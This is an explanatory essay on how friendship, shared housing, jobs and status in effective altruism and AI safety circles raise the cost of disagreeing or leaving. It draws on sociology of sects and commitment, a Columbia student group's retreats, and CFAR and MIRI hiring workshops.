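# Friendship, housing, jobs and status in AI safety recruitment, and the cost of disagreeing or leaving

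## How membership comes to include friends, home, work and standing

Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the AI safety community are overlapping groups whose members share ideas about how to reason, how to do good and how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence may become. Many members also rent rooms together, hire one another, date one another and care what the others think of them. A person who joined because of the arguments can find after a few years that most of her life involves the same group of people.

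Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It took its name around 2011, when its best-known cause was giving to effective charities in poor countries, and has since become a large source of recruits and money for AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs its main conferences and online forum and supports local groups, many of them at universities. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website that opened in 2009, and the essays on reasoning that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worried about very capable AI long before most computer scientists did. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came out of the same Berkeley circle in 2012 and teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. The AI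 safety community consists of the people, groups and funders working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to both EA and the rationalist community, though some have ties to neither.

### From a first friend to the whole bundle

Imagine an ordinary student who goes to a reading group on AI risk because a classmate invited her. The organizer (anyone who runs a group, event, office or programme that brings people in) remembers her name and introduces her to others. She likes them because they are curious and take her seriously, and a few become her friends before she has made up her mind about the arguments.

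After that she wants their respect. In a group devoted to ideas, people earn respect largely by handling the ideas well, which tends to mean reaching conclusions close to those of the respected members. Nobody has to reward agreement on purpose. A newcomer who can lay out the standard case for AI risk sounds informed, while one who rejects it must first respond to a large body of writing, in a style that takes months to learn.

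A student graduates and moves to Berkeley or London, where the AI safety jobs are. A friend forwards her an opening that few outsiders will see. The employer asks someone it trusts whether she is any good, which is a common form of gatekeeping (deciding who may enter a space, event or job). She takes a room in a group house, a home shared by members of the community. Her week is now full, so she calls her school friends less often, though no one told her to drop them.

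By now she has a bundle, which is a set of goods (friends, housing, work, standing, a sense of purpose) that one person gets from one community. Most members never have all of it. Plenty of people give to charity, read LessWrong at lunch and live among neighbours who have never heard of it, while some members of Leverage Research got work, housing, therapy and friends from that single organization. Any good in the bundle can act as a lever, meaning that it makes someone join, agree or stay for reasons other than the arguments, whether or not anyone intends it. A cheap room is a lever on a tenant who keeps quiet about a doubt to keep the room, but not on a housemate who would be just as happy living across town.

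Each added good gives a member more to lose by leaving. Her loss is whatever she can't replace elsewhere, so it depends on the world outside as much as on the group. The best life she could have without the group gets worse as old friendships lapse and her CV fills with work that few other employers want. Critics within effective altruism have pointed to independent AI safety researchers, analysts of wild animal welfare and full-time community builders as the people most affected.

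Disagreement also becomes riskier, even for someone who doesn't plan to leave. A quarrel with a colleague usually stays at the office, but here the colleague may also be a housemate and close to the person who reads grant applications. The pressure can affect what people believe as well as what they say. Someone who has just won a grant to study extinction risk from AI would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is small, and so would her friends with similar grants. Any doubts she has may stay too vague for her to consciously hide them.

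Other people then misread this silence. Suppose that 20 people discuss a claim about AI over dinner and 8 of them privately doubt it, but 6 of the doubters say nothing. A newcomer counts 2 sceptics in 20, or 10%, when the true share is 40%. She reasonably treats near-agreement among clever people as evidence for the claim. If she has doubts of her own, she now has a reason to keep quiet too, and the two who spoke look odder than they are. It is very hard for members of a group to tell whether they agree because the argument is good or only appear to agree because the doubters are silent.

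### A formula for the price of disagreeing

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

expected cost of dissent = p × Σ (v − a)

Here p is the chance that a person loses her place in the group for speaking up, v is the value to her of each good she gets there, and a is the value of the best replacement available outside. Σ means "add up over all the goods". The sum alone is roughly her exit cost, and multiplying it by p gives her expected loss from disagreeing once.

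Ruth and Daniel are two invented people who do the same job at the same AI safety nonprofit. Ruth gets only her job from the community. She lives in a suburb with her husband and sees friends from college. Daniel found his job, his room and nearly all his friends through the community. The values below are in arbitrary points.

| Good | Value in the group (v) | Value of replacement (a) | Loss (v − a) | Who stands to lose it |
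|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 50 | 40 | 10 | Ruth and Daniel |
| Room | 20 | 12 | 8 | Daniel |
| Friends | 40 | 10 | 30 | Daniel |

Ruth could lose 10 points and Daniel could lose 48. If each has a 10% risk of losing their place by objecting to the organization's strategy, the expected loss from objecting is 1 point for Ruth and 4.8 for Daniel. If both would value having spoken honestly at 3 points, Ruth speaks and Daniel keeps quiet, even though they have the same doubt and the same boss.

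Most of the difference comes from Daniel's friendships. If he were sure of keeping his friends whatever he said, his possible loss would fall to 18 points and his expected loss to 1.8, and he would speak too. A community that offers jobs and rooms will therefore discourage candour much less if its friendships survive disagreement.

The formula treats the loss as all or nothing, but a dissenter might keep the job and stop being invited to dinner. It also counts each replacement separately, although a person who has just lost a salary will struggle to rent a new room, and someone looking for both a job and a room will be slow to make new friends. People act on their own estimate of p, and they have little evidence for it where nobody has dissented recently. Some terms can be negative. A machine-learning engineer at a nonprofit could often earn far more at a technology company, so if she stays,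 it must be for something other than pay. A member who stops believing that the work matters loses her sense of purpose whether she stays or leaves.

### What sociologists found in churches and sects

The classic account of friendship preceding belief is Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), a study of a small sect on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. The paper calls the sect a cult, but "high-demand group" is a more exact term for a body that asks for much of a member's time, loyalty and private life. Most of the sect's converts lived together, pooled their wages and spent their free hours recruiting. The paper disguises the sect's name, but Breschel's encyclopedia entry on Lofland's work identifies it as the early American branch of the Unification Church.

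The fieldwork ran from early 1962 to mid-1963 and included interviews with converts, their families and workmates, and people who looked into the group without joining. It produced a model with seven conditions, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts. The future convert suffers from some long-lasting tension, sees problems in religious terms, and has become a seeker, dissatisfied with ordinary churches. She meets the group at a turning point such as a move, a lost job or the end of her studies. She grows fond of a member. Her ties outside the group are weak, or the people she is close to live far away or don't know what is going on. A person who meets these six conditions may say that she believes, but to commit her life to the group she also needs the seventh, daily contact with people who have already done so.

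People grew attached to members while they still doubted the doctrine, so that, in the authors' words, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." One graduate student had already turned his life over to the group's leader and still spent some weeks trying to reconcile her teaching with his intellect. Personal ties could also lead people to leave. A newly married student whose wife was miserable at the meetings tearfully quit one night. He still thought the message was probably true, and stopped believing it only months later.

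Housing also played a part. One convert's sister kept her private apartment through about 11 months of pressure. Within two months of moving into the communal house, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Those who accepted the doctrine but kept their distance from the core group did not take an active part.

By mid-1963 the sect had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. They fitted their model to the same people whose cases had suggested it, and they warned that it might not generalize. Breschel reports that Lofland later said it was never meant for wider use. Other researchers tried it on other groups anyway. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) found little support for the whole model among American converts to Nichiren Shoshu Buddhism, though bonds with members and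 intensive interaction did matter. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) reviewed ten case studies and singled out the same two conditions. A reading group followed by a shared house would supply both, through friendship and daily contact. The rest of the model fits AI safety badly, since a claim about what a computer system will do is open to evidence in a way that a claim about spirits is not.

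Ties to members also help explain who stays. Everton's *Networks and Religion* cites figures from a doomsday group that Stark and the sociologist William Bainbridge studied. Among the leaders' direct relatives, 14% quit, compared with 25% of people related only to those relatives and two-thirds of members with no family in the group. Relatives may also have believed more firmly, so the figures don't show how much attachment, rather than conviction, kept them in the group.

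A better test is to look for people who take part without much wanting to. Everton describes the argument that Black churches in the rural American South were "semi-involuntary" because they had long supplied mutual aid, education and many of the available routes to status. If some people came mainly to protect their standing, they should have come just often enough to be seen. In a survey from 1979–80, 40.7% of Black respondents in the rural South attended a few times a month, against 30.5% in the urban South and 20.9% outside the South. This fits the prediction, but the survey measured social ties crudely, by how often people saw friends. Everton also explains that close-knit groups get more conformity because members can watch one another, gossip travels, and everyone has friends to lose. A dense network therefore raises both p and the sum in the formula.

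Howard Becker, another sociologist, studied commitment through work rather than religion. In "Notes on the Concept of Commitment" (1960), he asked why people stick to a course of action when something better turns up. He answered that they have made side bets, which tie unrelated interests to that course. A house buyer who has bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 would lose the bet by going higher, so he can bargain as if he had no choice. Most side bets are more ordinary, as when an employee who wants to change jobs finds that a pension, seniority and a settled routine all depend on staying. The essay is conceptual, with illustrations from interviews with Chicago schoolteachers and other sources. Its sharpest observation is that side bets accumulate through small acts, none of which feels like a commitment. Taking a room near the office would be one such act.

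Tests of Becker's idea have had mixed results. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited*, a 1997 article, starts from a review of 50 studies that gave the theory little support, and attributes this partly to how the studies measured commitment. Later research that measured what employees would sacrifice by leaving found strong support. *Life's chances and choices* compares two solicitors, one successful and one not, and finds that outside investments helped to lock people in, but so did the stories they told themselves afterwards about why staying had made sense. A member whose friends, home, work and standing are all tied to the group may therefore sincerely report that she stays only because of the arguments.

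In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving, from voice, which means complaining in the hope of change. He argued that voice can weaken when exit is too easy. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to the road, so the railway was under little pressure to improve. People who cannot easily leave sometimes complain more, but Hirschman also argued that voice draws force from the threat of exit, and that organizations with heavy penalties for leaving can suppress both. A researcher with other offers can convincingly threaten to leave unless a problem is fixed, but Daniel can't.

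In "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994), the economist of religion Laurence Iannaccone gave the standard explanation for why people want to belong to groups that demand so much of them. A congregation's singing, fellowship and mutual help depend on everyone's effort, and half-hearted members enjoy them without contributing. As *Managing Religious Risk* summarizes it, these free riders spoil the experience for committed members. Strict rules drive free riders away by making people, in Iannaccone's words, "participate fully or not at all" (quoted in Wright 2008, *Strict vs. Lax Churches*), and those who remain get more from one another. In survey data on American denominations, Iannaccone found that members of stricter churches attended and gave more, had more of their friends in the congregation and belonged to fewer outside groups.

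On leaving, Wright notes that members of a strict church have invested a lot there and have probably not built up a social life elsewhere. *Bridging Alone* (2019) attributes this partly to time and money. It also describes conservative congregations as "one-stop shops" that meet educational, social and emotional needs, so that members may feel no need of secular clubs. Ferguson (2014) found, however, that prohibitions affected a congregation's growth only where they suited the kind of people it could hope to attract.

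Religious believers can object to this account that they belong because they think their faith is true. Wright quotes the Christian writer Albert Mohler, who says evangelicals accept serious social consequences because they believe the Gospel. People who work on AI risk can likewise say they took the job, and often a pay cut, because they found the case convincing, and many no doubt did. Iannaccone's theory explains how a demanding group can hold together but leaves open whether its members are right. A person can stay both because the reasons are good and because they value the people around them.

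### Levers that somebody pulls and levers that nobody does

The sect in *Becoming a World-Saver* deliberately used its communal houses to draw people in. Members gave top priority to getting people who were interested but not yet committed to move in, and they posed as seekers at other groups' religious meetings to find recruits.

In effective altruism and AI safety, friends, housing, work and status often come together without anyone planning it. People recommend friends for jobs because they know their friends' work. They share houses because rent in Berkeley is high. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone will enjoy the company of people who don't find that strange. Many other cases are partly planned. For example, an organizer may pay for a weekly dinner both because dinners keep people coming and because they like the people.

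Evidence of intent includes what organizers wrote to each other or to funders, whether a benefit depends on agreement, and what happened to people's housing and friendships when they objected. Intent matters a great deal for blame and for the remedy, since an organizer can stop a tactic but cannot order people to like each other less. It matters much less to a tenant who is afraid of losing her home, because she will be about as quiet whether or not anyone intended that.

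### The case for a close community

Some members want the community to offer more than professional ties. *Thoughts on building a community beyond professional affiliation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this. Its author found people in EA who were kind and thoughtful and who acted on their concerns, and argues that these traits grow stronger when such people spend time together. Choices that would baffle most acquaintances, such as a career spent helping shrimp, then become normal enough to make. The essay acknowledges the risks of groupthink, threats to independence and future conflicts of interest, but argues that nobody escapes such pressures by leaving, because every other social circle has its own norms and biases.

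That reply is strong, since a graduate who joins a bank also picks up friends, habits and a convenient set of beliefs. But the essay's best evidence supports the worry as well as the hope. The author imagines having been less involved in EA and concludes that the cause would have been what friends respected, not disagreement with the ideas. If friends can keep someone out of a movement whose arguments she would have accepted, they can also keep her in after she has come to doubt them. For someone thinking of stepping back, the essay's most important advice is that people should be decent to others regardless of how engaged they are, and without calculating the impact.

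Critics within the movement answer that problems arise when one group is both a community, which looks after its members whether or not they agree, and a campaign, which needs agreement but not friendship. The group a member relies on for support is then also where she applies for jobs and is judged on her usefulness. In a chess club she could earn respect by being funny or reliable, but in EA the respect that counts tends to go to work that others think important, which draws people towards fashionable topics. Defenders reply that many people would never have changed careers without a local group as an easier first step. They add that prizes for criticism can address groupthink, though critics say these help only if readers are able to change their minds.

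Churches, universities and company towns also bundle goods, but they differ on the formula's variables. A church gives friends and standing but seldom a salary, and a member who falls out with one congregation can often join another of the same faith. A university gives a student a room, friends, status and perhaps a job. But students expect to leave after a few years with a degree that employers elsewhere accept, so *a* stays high, and tenure protects the professors who stay by lowering *p*. The company town had neither safeguard. At Pullman, Illinois, the firm that built railway cars also owned the workers' houses. In 1894 it cut wages without lowering rents, and the workers who went on strike were defying their landlord as well as their employer.

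AI safety has no single landlord or employer, and its technical staff have skills that employers elsewhere want. But it also has few large funders, a small pool of people who give references, and no equivalent of tenure. The remedy members most often recommend to one another is finding a second community, so that trouble in one part of life does not spread to the rest. Others object that a shy person with a new baby and one good circle of friends may not have time for another.

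## Columbia University's student group: a fellowship, a conference and a retreat

Dave Banerjee first heard about Columbia University's effective altruism group in his first year, when it was rumoured to be a cult. He joined anyway, became its president and resigned in 2023. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023), he describes how the group gave him friends, standing and a new set of beliefs, and how he then tried to do the same for other students. He was angry when he wrote it, and warned readers that the tone was harsher than he intended. The post received 381 points and 110 comments on the EA Forum, many of them from people who ran student groups.

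### From a weekly course to a five-day retreat

A friend of Banerjee's was taking the group's introductory course, the Arete Fellowship, in which students discuss effective altruism weekly with a facilitator. The friend came back from each session with something new to talk about. Banerjee enrolled in the spring and loved it. He disliked what he saw as a sellout culture at Columbia, and he felt he had found his people in these students who cared about improving the world.

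When the course ended, Banerjee asked the organizers how he could do more. They told him about EA Global, the movement's main conference, which was coming up in San Francisco, and about a retreat for longtermist community builders. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a high moral priority, and its supporters often consider AI safety one of the most important ways to do that. He applied to both events and got in, and was in San Francisco three months after first getting involved.

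At the conference, he had about thirty one-on-one conversations, met people who made him more ambitious, and felt welcome. At the retreat that followed, he felt lost. People talked about ideas he had never come across, and he nodded and occasionally said that they made sense. After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his views too much. But almost everyone he spoke to thought AI safety was the most important cause, and by the end he agreed and went home calling himself a longtermist.

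Banerjee became president shortly afterwards. In the last week of a course he was leading, he asked the students which problem they thought most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, though neither of those two had any background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania. The students got on well, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously, even though he knew that persuading them wasn't supposed to be the goal.

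His own doubts formed over several months. He reread critics of the movement, including *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, an essay on why a movement with so many job applicants still lacked the kinds of talent it most wanted. He decided he had been duped, and after a year as president he stepped down and left the community.

### Belonging, invitations and the burden of proof

Banerjee felt he belonged well before he had a view about AI. Lofland and Stark found the same order among converts to the sect they studied, though it is also common for a student to like a club and later come to share its opinions. The friendships gave him a reason to go to San Francisco, where he heard the arguments from people he already wanted to be like.

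The invitations flattered him too. He calls the retreat "seemingly exclusive", and for a first-year student, getting into a selective event is a sign that impressive people see promise in him. The events may be easier to get into than they look. A student-group organizer, writing on the account of CEA's groups team, admitted to having badly misjudged the odds of getting into EA Global. It accepted about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, and its 2025 Bay Area conference accepted about half of the first-time undergraduates who applied. These figures are for later years than Banerjee's and don't cover the retreat, but they suggest that students can attach more prestige to a place than the competition for it justifies.

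At the retreat and at later events, Banerjee found that people thought better of him when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety. He says his reasons were poor, and hardly anyone asked for them. After he changed his mind, he had to explain himself whenever the subject came up, while a student who prioritized AI safety could say so without explaining. The cost formula leaves out this burden, which is smaller but falls on a dissenter in every conversation, even if nobody would drop her.

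Some commenters described different experiences. One remembered senior members losing interest because the commenter's argument for agreeing with them was sloppy, and another said that senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area had pressed them hard on why they worried about AI. A third tried to reconcile these accounts by suggesting that the easy approval comes mostly from group leaders and other students, especially in casual talk, where saying that AI is the big risk fits in and saying something unusual invites questions. If so, the pressure is strongest on the newest members, who mostly meet other students and have the least practice at defending an unpopular view.

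It can also make people hide what they think. One commenter said a fairly new member of a university group had told them that she "should" believe AI safety or longtermism was the top cause. Asked what her actual priority was, she said mental health. She seemed guilty about it and expected others to judge her, because the other people she had asked had all given the same answer. The story is second-hand and a few years old, but it is a real example of someone keeping her doubts to herself.

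### Why a retreat makes it hard to disagree

Banerjee thinks retreats make people drop their usual caution about strange ideas. A newcomer is in an unfamiliar place, often among people who already know one another. Disagreeing with an organizer draws attention to her when she least wants it, so she glosses over her doubts to fit in.

She also has no time to check what she hears, because the schedule is full of conversations and she came to meet people. If someone makes a confident claim about AI at lunch, she would have to miss the afternoon to read the counterarguments. So she takes that claim on trust, and many others after it. She can look into them when she gets home, but by then she already believes them strongly, and questioning them means arguing against clever people she liked.

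Banerjee's caution after each conversation failed because many small updates add up to a large one, even when the opinions behind them come from the same few sources. Suppose a student arrives thinking there is a 10% chance that AI safety is the most important cause, which is odds of 1 to 9. She talks to 20 people who all say it is, and lets each of them raise her odds by only a fifth. Together they multiply her odds by about 38, and she leaves 81% confident. That would be reasonable if each of the 20 had worked out the question alone. If they had all taken their view from the same two writers, she would have only two independent opinions to go on, and should be about 14% confident. A retreat for longtermist community builders is also likely to attract people who already hold that view, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence.

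Another commenter said the description matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly well, and that they had felt like the only one there who experienced it that way. Someone who had worked with CFAR said its workshops deliberately used the same intensity to teach methods of thinking, never a conclusion about AI.

Banerjee also thought it a bad sign if people feel they would risk a relationship by no longer appearing impactful. A student who feels this way can't treat a change of mind as purely intellectual, because she may lose the friend who would have helped her think it through.

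### The student who left a club he or she had helped restart

One commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* described a nearly identical experience at another university that ended worse. This student had helped restart the local club and planned to lead it. Almost all the regular members, including the president, focused on AI safety, and most conversations turned to it. According to the student, those members found it easier to win recognition from senior people in the city's effective altruism group, make contacts and get funding. The student and a partner ran a philosophy group, but it eventually stopped.

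The student also felt sure that CEA would have provided money if the student had falsely claimed to prioritize AI safety, but wasn't willing to do so. Nobody tested that belief, and other commenters pointed out that funders still supported a lot of work on global health. But such a belief would keep people quiet even if it were mistaken.

By the time they wrote the account, the student was almost completely estranged from the club and regretted it, because they had enjoyed everyone's company. A few members, including a senior person who worked in the field, had been willing to talk seriously about objections to AI safety, and the student was grateful to them. No one seems to have thrown the student out. The friendships depended on going to the club, which was no longer about the things the student had come for, and they faded when the student stopped going.

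Such a loss may be harder for young people. *Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people* warns that young and uncertain members can find it difficult to leave effective altruism, and that the movement can come to fill unintended roles in their lives. Undergraduates have had little time to make friends or build a career elsewhere.

### What organizers and others replied

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, thanked Banerjee and apologized for his experience, since he had attended one of her team's events. She said the team screened the organizers it supported by putting counterarguments to them in interviews, and most often turned a group down because its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. CEA (2023) similarly reported that September that most applicants rejected from its mentoring programmes were not yet able or comfortable enough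 to talk about complicated EA ideas. This screening should catch someone in the state Banerjee was in after his retreat, though McCurdy conceded that it makes mistakes. It is less helpful to a well-read sceptic, whose problem is how other members treat her.

McCurdy disagreed that retreats work mainly by disabling people's judgement. She argued that people seldom set aside time in ordinary life to think about big ideas and whether to act on them. At a retreat they can, and they meet people who have changed careers, which makes changing their own seem like a real option. She often felt out of place at her first retreats and thought that was bad, but she still considered them hugely valuable. It helped that she could go home to another community whose members would challenge the ideas. She strongly favoured everyone having such a community and a safe way to leave.

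Friends outside the movement can raise objections that nobody raised at the retreat. But an organizer can't provide such friends, and the students who most need them may be those who joined because they hadn't found a group where they belonged anywhere else. Banerjee himself returned from the retreat to a club he was about to run.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that he might have held very different ones in a different social circle. He thought the problem was hard to avoid in any group that tries both to find out what is true and to change the world, because someone who believes the end of the world is near will see a person who disagrees as at best useless and at worst harmful. He suggested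 that local groups make this worse because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. He added that leading researchers were often much less certain than the general mood implied.

MacAskill's main proposal was that AI safety should become a separate movement, so that effective altruism could return to a question with several possible answers. Some commenters feared that each side would then have fewer people to disagree with. Another suggested that AI safety might do better with no movement at all, since most people who work on global health manage without one. Separation would let a student doubt the case for AI safety and still belong to the effective altruism group, but it wouldn't help a student whose friends were all in the AI safety group, since its members meet because they agree on that case.

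A few people questioned whether there was much to fix. One wrote that if AI safety really is where people can do the most good, it ought to dominate. The best reply was that a group can promote AI safety openly, but should not invite students to find their own path and then steer them towards a particular one. Another commenter defended pressure more frankly, arguing that some people need a push before they will take unusual ideas seriously and are often grateful afterwards, and that others who commit for social reasons may still do useful work. The commenter did not fully endorse this argument, but wasn't sure that a group should always put careful belief ahead of impact. This is about as clear a defence of using friendship to influence people as anyone offers, and a student could reasonably want to hear it before accepting the group's invitation.

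### How far the account holds up

Banerjee had only weak evidence that his own course produced unthinking converts. As one commenter noted, two students out of five choosing AI safety is a weak sign of groupthink, and a better test would be whether they could explain their reasons in their own words. Another asked why students should need a background in AI to prioritize it when nobody expects those who choose climate change to have a degree in climate science. Someone who had sat in on Arete sessions at Ivy League universities saw what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments.

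After the five students answered, Banerjee encouraged two of them and neglected the other three. If only those two had stayed, AI safety's share of the cohort would have risen from 40% to 100% without any student changing their mind, and the next newcomer would have met a group that seemed unanimous. Banerjee concedes something close to this when he says he suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators shape opinion, and that people who become deeply involved mostly held similar views already.

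The San Francisco retreat turned him into a longtermist within days, while the retreat he ran himself converted nobody, although he half wanted it to. Both took students out of their usual surroundings. But nearly all his own guests were beginners, whereas in San Francisco he was a beginner among people who were already convinced. In this very small sample, the other people at the retreat mattered more than its format.

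A facilitator in Cyprus described roughly the opposite arrangement. This person turned down the chance to start a local group, for fear that one cause would take over, and led CEA's online course instead. The participants had no one above them to impress and no circle of friends to join, and they went on to a mixture of AI safety, climate change, biological risks and founding charities. One facilitator's impression isn't conclusive, and people who sign up for an online course may differ from those who join a campus club. Still, this mixture is what one would expect if friends and status had been narrowing the range of answers.

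It is hard to judge how typical Columbia was, because Banerjee knew other groups only through conversations with organizers at selective American universities. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada recognized none of his complaints in their own group. That group ran no introductory course, didn't try to convert anyone, and helped students with practical projects, such as a cheap air purifier, whether or not they identified with the movement. The organizer suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. But a former organizer at Yale wrote that nearly everyone they knew who had been around long enough to run a group eventually realized that the community had shaped their beliefs in ways that were hard to trace. Some left, some took a break, and others carried on with more emotional distance.

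Banerjee seems to have lost little by leaving. He still thought the Columbia organizers were an awesome community and planned to go on spending time with them. He had a year left of his computer science degree and said he would use the time to work out his own priorities. According to his later profile on the Forum, he graduated in December 2024, went through several AI safety training and research programmes, and became a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. His CV also includes a spell as a security engineer at a hedge fund. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, now lists him as a mentor.

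The best-known student critic of recruitment into AI safety now works in AI safety and trains others. He doesn't say why he came back. He may have thought the question through, as he promised, and reached the same answer for better reasons. Rapid progress in AI may have persuaded him, as it has persuaded many people with no link to effective altruism, or the jobs and people he knew may have drawn him back. His public attack on the movement's methods did not shut him out of the field. That is reassuring about what happens to people who dissent, though a critic who left for good would have no such profile to find.

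### Two other students

*I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA* (2023) came out months before Banerjee's post and is more about shame than pressure. Its author had taken the same route of introductory course, conferences and retreats, and was leading a university group at the time. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, the author felt called on to answer for other people's conduct, and objected to money moving from poor countries to AI researchers. The author had once been proud of the EA label but was now embarrassed by it. Like Banerjee, the author meant to stay friends with the people, and also planned to pledge money to charity.

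One reply came from someone who worked in AI safety and had also never felt comfortable in effective altruism. They stayed because it was useful and because the people who came closest to sharing their values were there, which would make leaving entirely difficult. They guessed that staying connected was worth more to them than to someone in global health. They were probably right, since a malaria specialist can find colleagues and employers all over the world who have never heard of the movement, while an AI safety researcher in 2023 could find far fewer.

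Dahlgren, in *On my relation to effective altruism*, describes a happier experience. While studying for a master's degree, Dahlgren went to seminars, conferences and retreats and found them "tremendously valuable", professionally and personally. Dahlgren cares mainly about preventing human extinction and has spent more time on AI safety than on any other cause, but is wary of adopting the movement as an identity for fear of becoming less open-minded. The essay is good evidence that a student can enjoy these events and still keep some distance from the movement. It is weaker evidence about the consequences of disagreeing, because Dahlgren holds the priorities that Banerjee says no one had to defend.

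### What has changed since 2023

In October 2024 CEA announced extra support for groups at ten universities, including Columbia. It wants these groups to be "principles-first", meaning that they teach general ideas, such as impartiality and weighing trade-offs, and are not tied to any one cause. It also wants students to be able to test their ideas and change their minds. CEA admitted in a footnote that organizers had sometimes been too hyped or overly zealous, but said the groups were now pretty far from that.

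On paper this addresses much of Banerjee's complaint, but the targets do so less well. By 2026–27, CEA wanted each group to have at least 50 students a year finishing the introductory course, 15 to 20 members going to conferences, and 8 or more newly committed people taking significant action. It also wanted at least two groups to set an example in good reasoning, and said that organizers should not chase the numbers naively. But conference tickets are easier to count than students who felt free to disagree, which is the difficulty MacAskill had pointed out. CEA judged its own retreat for these organizers, held in Boston that August, partly by how much it raised their motivation for community building, which went from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10. That increase is consistent with everything Banerjee said about retreats.

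CEA later dropped its usual winter retreat for organizers because it lacked staff time and other work fitted its plans better. It was considering a summer retreat instead. Growth has since become the priority. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, from February 2026, reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in a year, against a target of 7.5–10%.

The separation that MacAskill wanted has partly happened. According to *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), the number of AI safety groups at universities grew within a few years from almost none to about 70, many of them offshoots of effective altruism groups. Columbia has one, the Columbia AI Alignment Club, which runs a reading group and supports student research. A first-year student curious about AI risk can now go straight there, and will at least know from the club's name what its members think is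 important.

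## CFAR and MIRI: workshops that led to jobs, and accounts from inside

A student could win friends and approval at Banerjee's retreats, but nobody there was deciding whether to employ him. At some of the workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran together in California from 2018, guests were being considered for jobs. They lived together for several days, talked about their feelings and about how AI might kill everyone, and ate with people who might hire them.

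CFAR and MIRI had separate staff and did different work, and a former CFAR staff member recalled that between 2015 and 2018 most of CFAR's work had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI. But CFAR also ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a two-to-three-week program meant to steer promising people towards MIRI, and CFAR staff watched for likely candidates at ordinary workshops.

The link became much closer in February 2018, when CFAR staff started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop for about 15 people that ran roughly nine times a year. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers to help teach because it wanted to hire. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR, said in late 2019 that staff had spent about half of their workshop days over the past year on programmes for possible AI safety researchers. When someone guessed in 2021 that CFAR was 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, Salamon answered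 that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

Salamon disliked hearing people describe AIRCS as outreach. She saw its main purpose as helping people think sensibly about a very disorienting subject. Many guests came several times, with months of ordinary life in between, which she called a slow acculturation. She had repeatedly seen newcomers wonder whether they now had to move across the country or change jobs. Some found their friends' problems trivial, or doubted that they could still have a real conversation with them. She thought these reactions were mistakes and wanted CFAR to help people get past them.

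Her list suggests that a belief can by itself raise the cost of leaving. If someone comes to think the world may end soon and their old friends aren't worried, those friends' company becomes worth less to them. In the formula for the cost of dissent, *a* falls, even without a quarrel or a move. People who share the fear become better company by comparison, and at AIRCS a participant could meet a houseful of them.

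### Arthur Milchior's job interview

Arthur Milchior, a French computer scientist who had done postdoctoral research in logic, applied to MIRI in 2019. He needed a job and had seen a post urging every software engineer in effective altruism to apply if they could imagine working there. He didn't consider himself part of the movement, but he chose to let MIRI decide.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, had written that post and handled Milchior's application. He titled an online question-and-answer session *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He was both a recruiter and a speaker at the workshop Milchior attended.

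Milchior passed a quiz and two one-hour calls. He told his interviewer that he had only skimmed MIRI's work and wasn't convinced that the risk was serious, and he assumed that this would end his application. Instead, MIRI invited him to an AIRCS workshop at its own expense and paid him to spend 14 hours on a programming task. Two hours at that rate was more than a day's pay for a French PhD student. Around the same time, he read criticism of MIRI, including the claim that it was a cult, but found it hard to be frightened by this when MIRI had just given him the best wage of his life. Shlegeris later explained that the rate was below what a Bay Area contractor would charge and pointed out that paying for trial work is good practice.

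The workshop lasted four days and five nights. Some sessions were about AI, and others taught CFAR's reasoning techniques, which guests practised on problems from their own lives. Milchior's biggest problem was that he had no salary, and the person teaching him how to solve it might later tell MIRI what they thought of him. The workshop also included a lot of "circling", a group exercise in which people put their present feelings into words. Milchior understood that he should be as honest as possible in front of people who were considering him for an internship.

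A MIRI employee told Milchior to think of the event as a chance to socialize and perhaps network, not as a job interview. He believed that the staff were sincere and that nobody was taking notes on him, but he still chose his words carefully. When Shlegeris gave a talk on how soon computers might be able to simulate a brain, and asked the guests what was wrong with it, Milchior offered a modest objection. He kept back his real objection, that technology doesn't start working just because the hardware is big enough, because it would have been hard to explain and he thought it wouldn't help his application. He had come partly to learn why MIRI wanted programmers, but by the end he felt it would be in bad taste to remind anyone that he hoped to be hired as one.

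On a trip to the beach, he finally told Shlegeris that he found the mix of workshop and interview difficult. He said it would be easier if he already had an answer, then quickly added that he wasn't asking for one. He later called this dishonest. He expected a no and would have liked to hear it, but feared that asking would hurt his chances.

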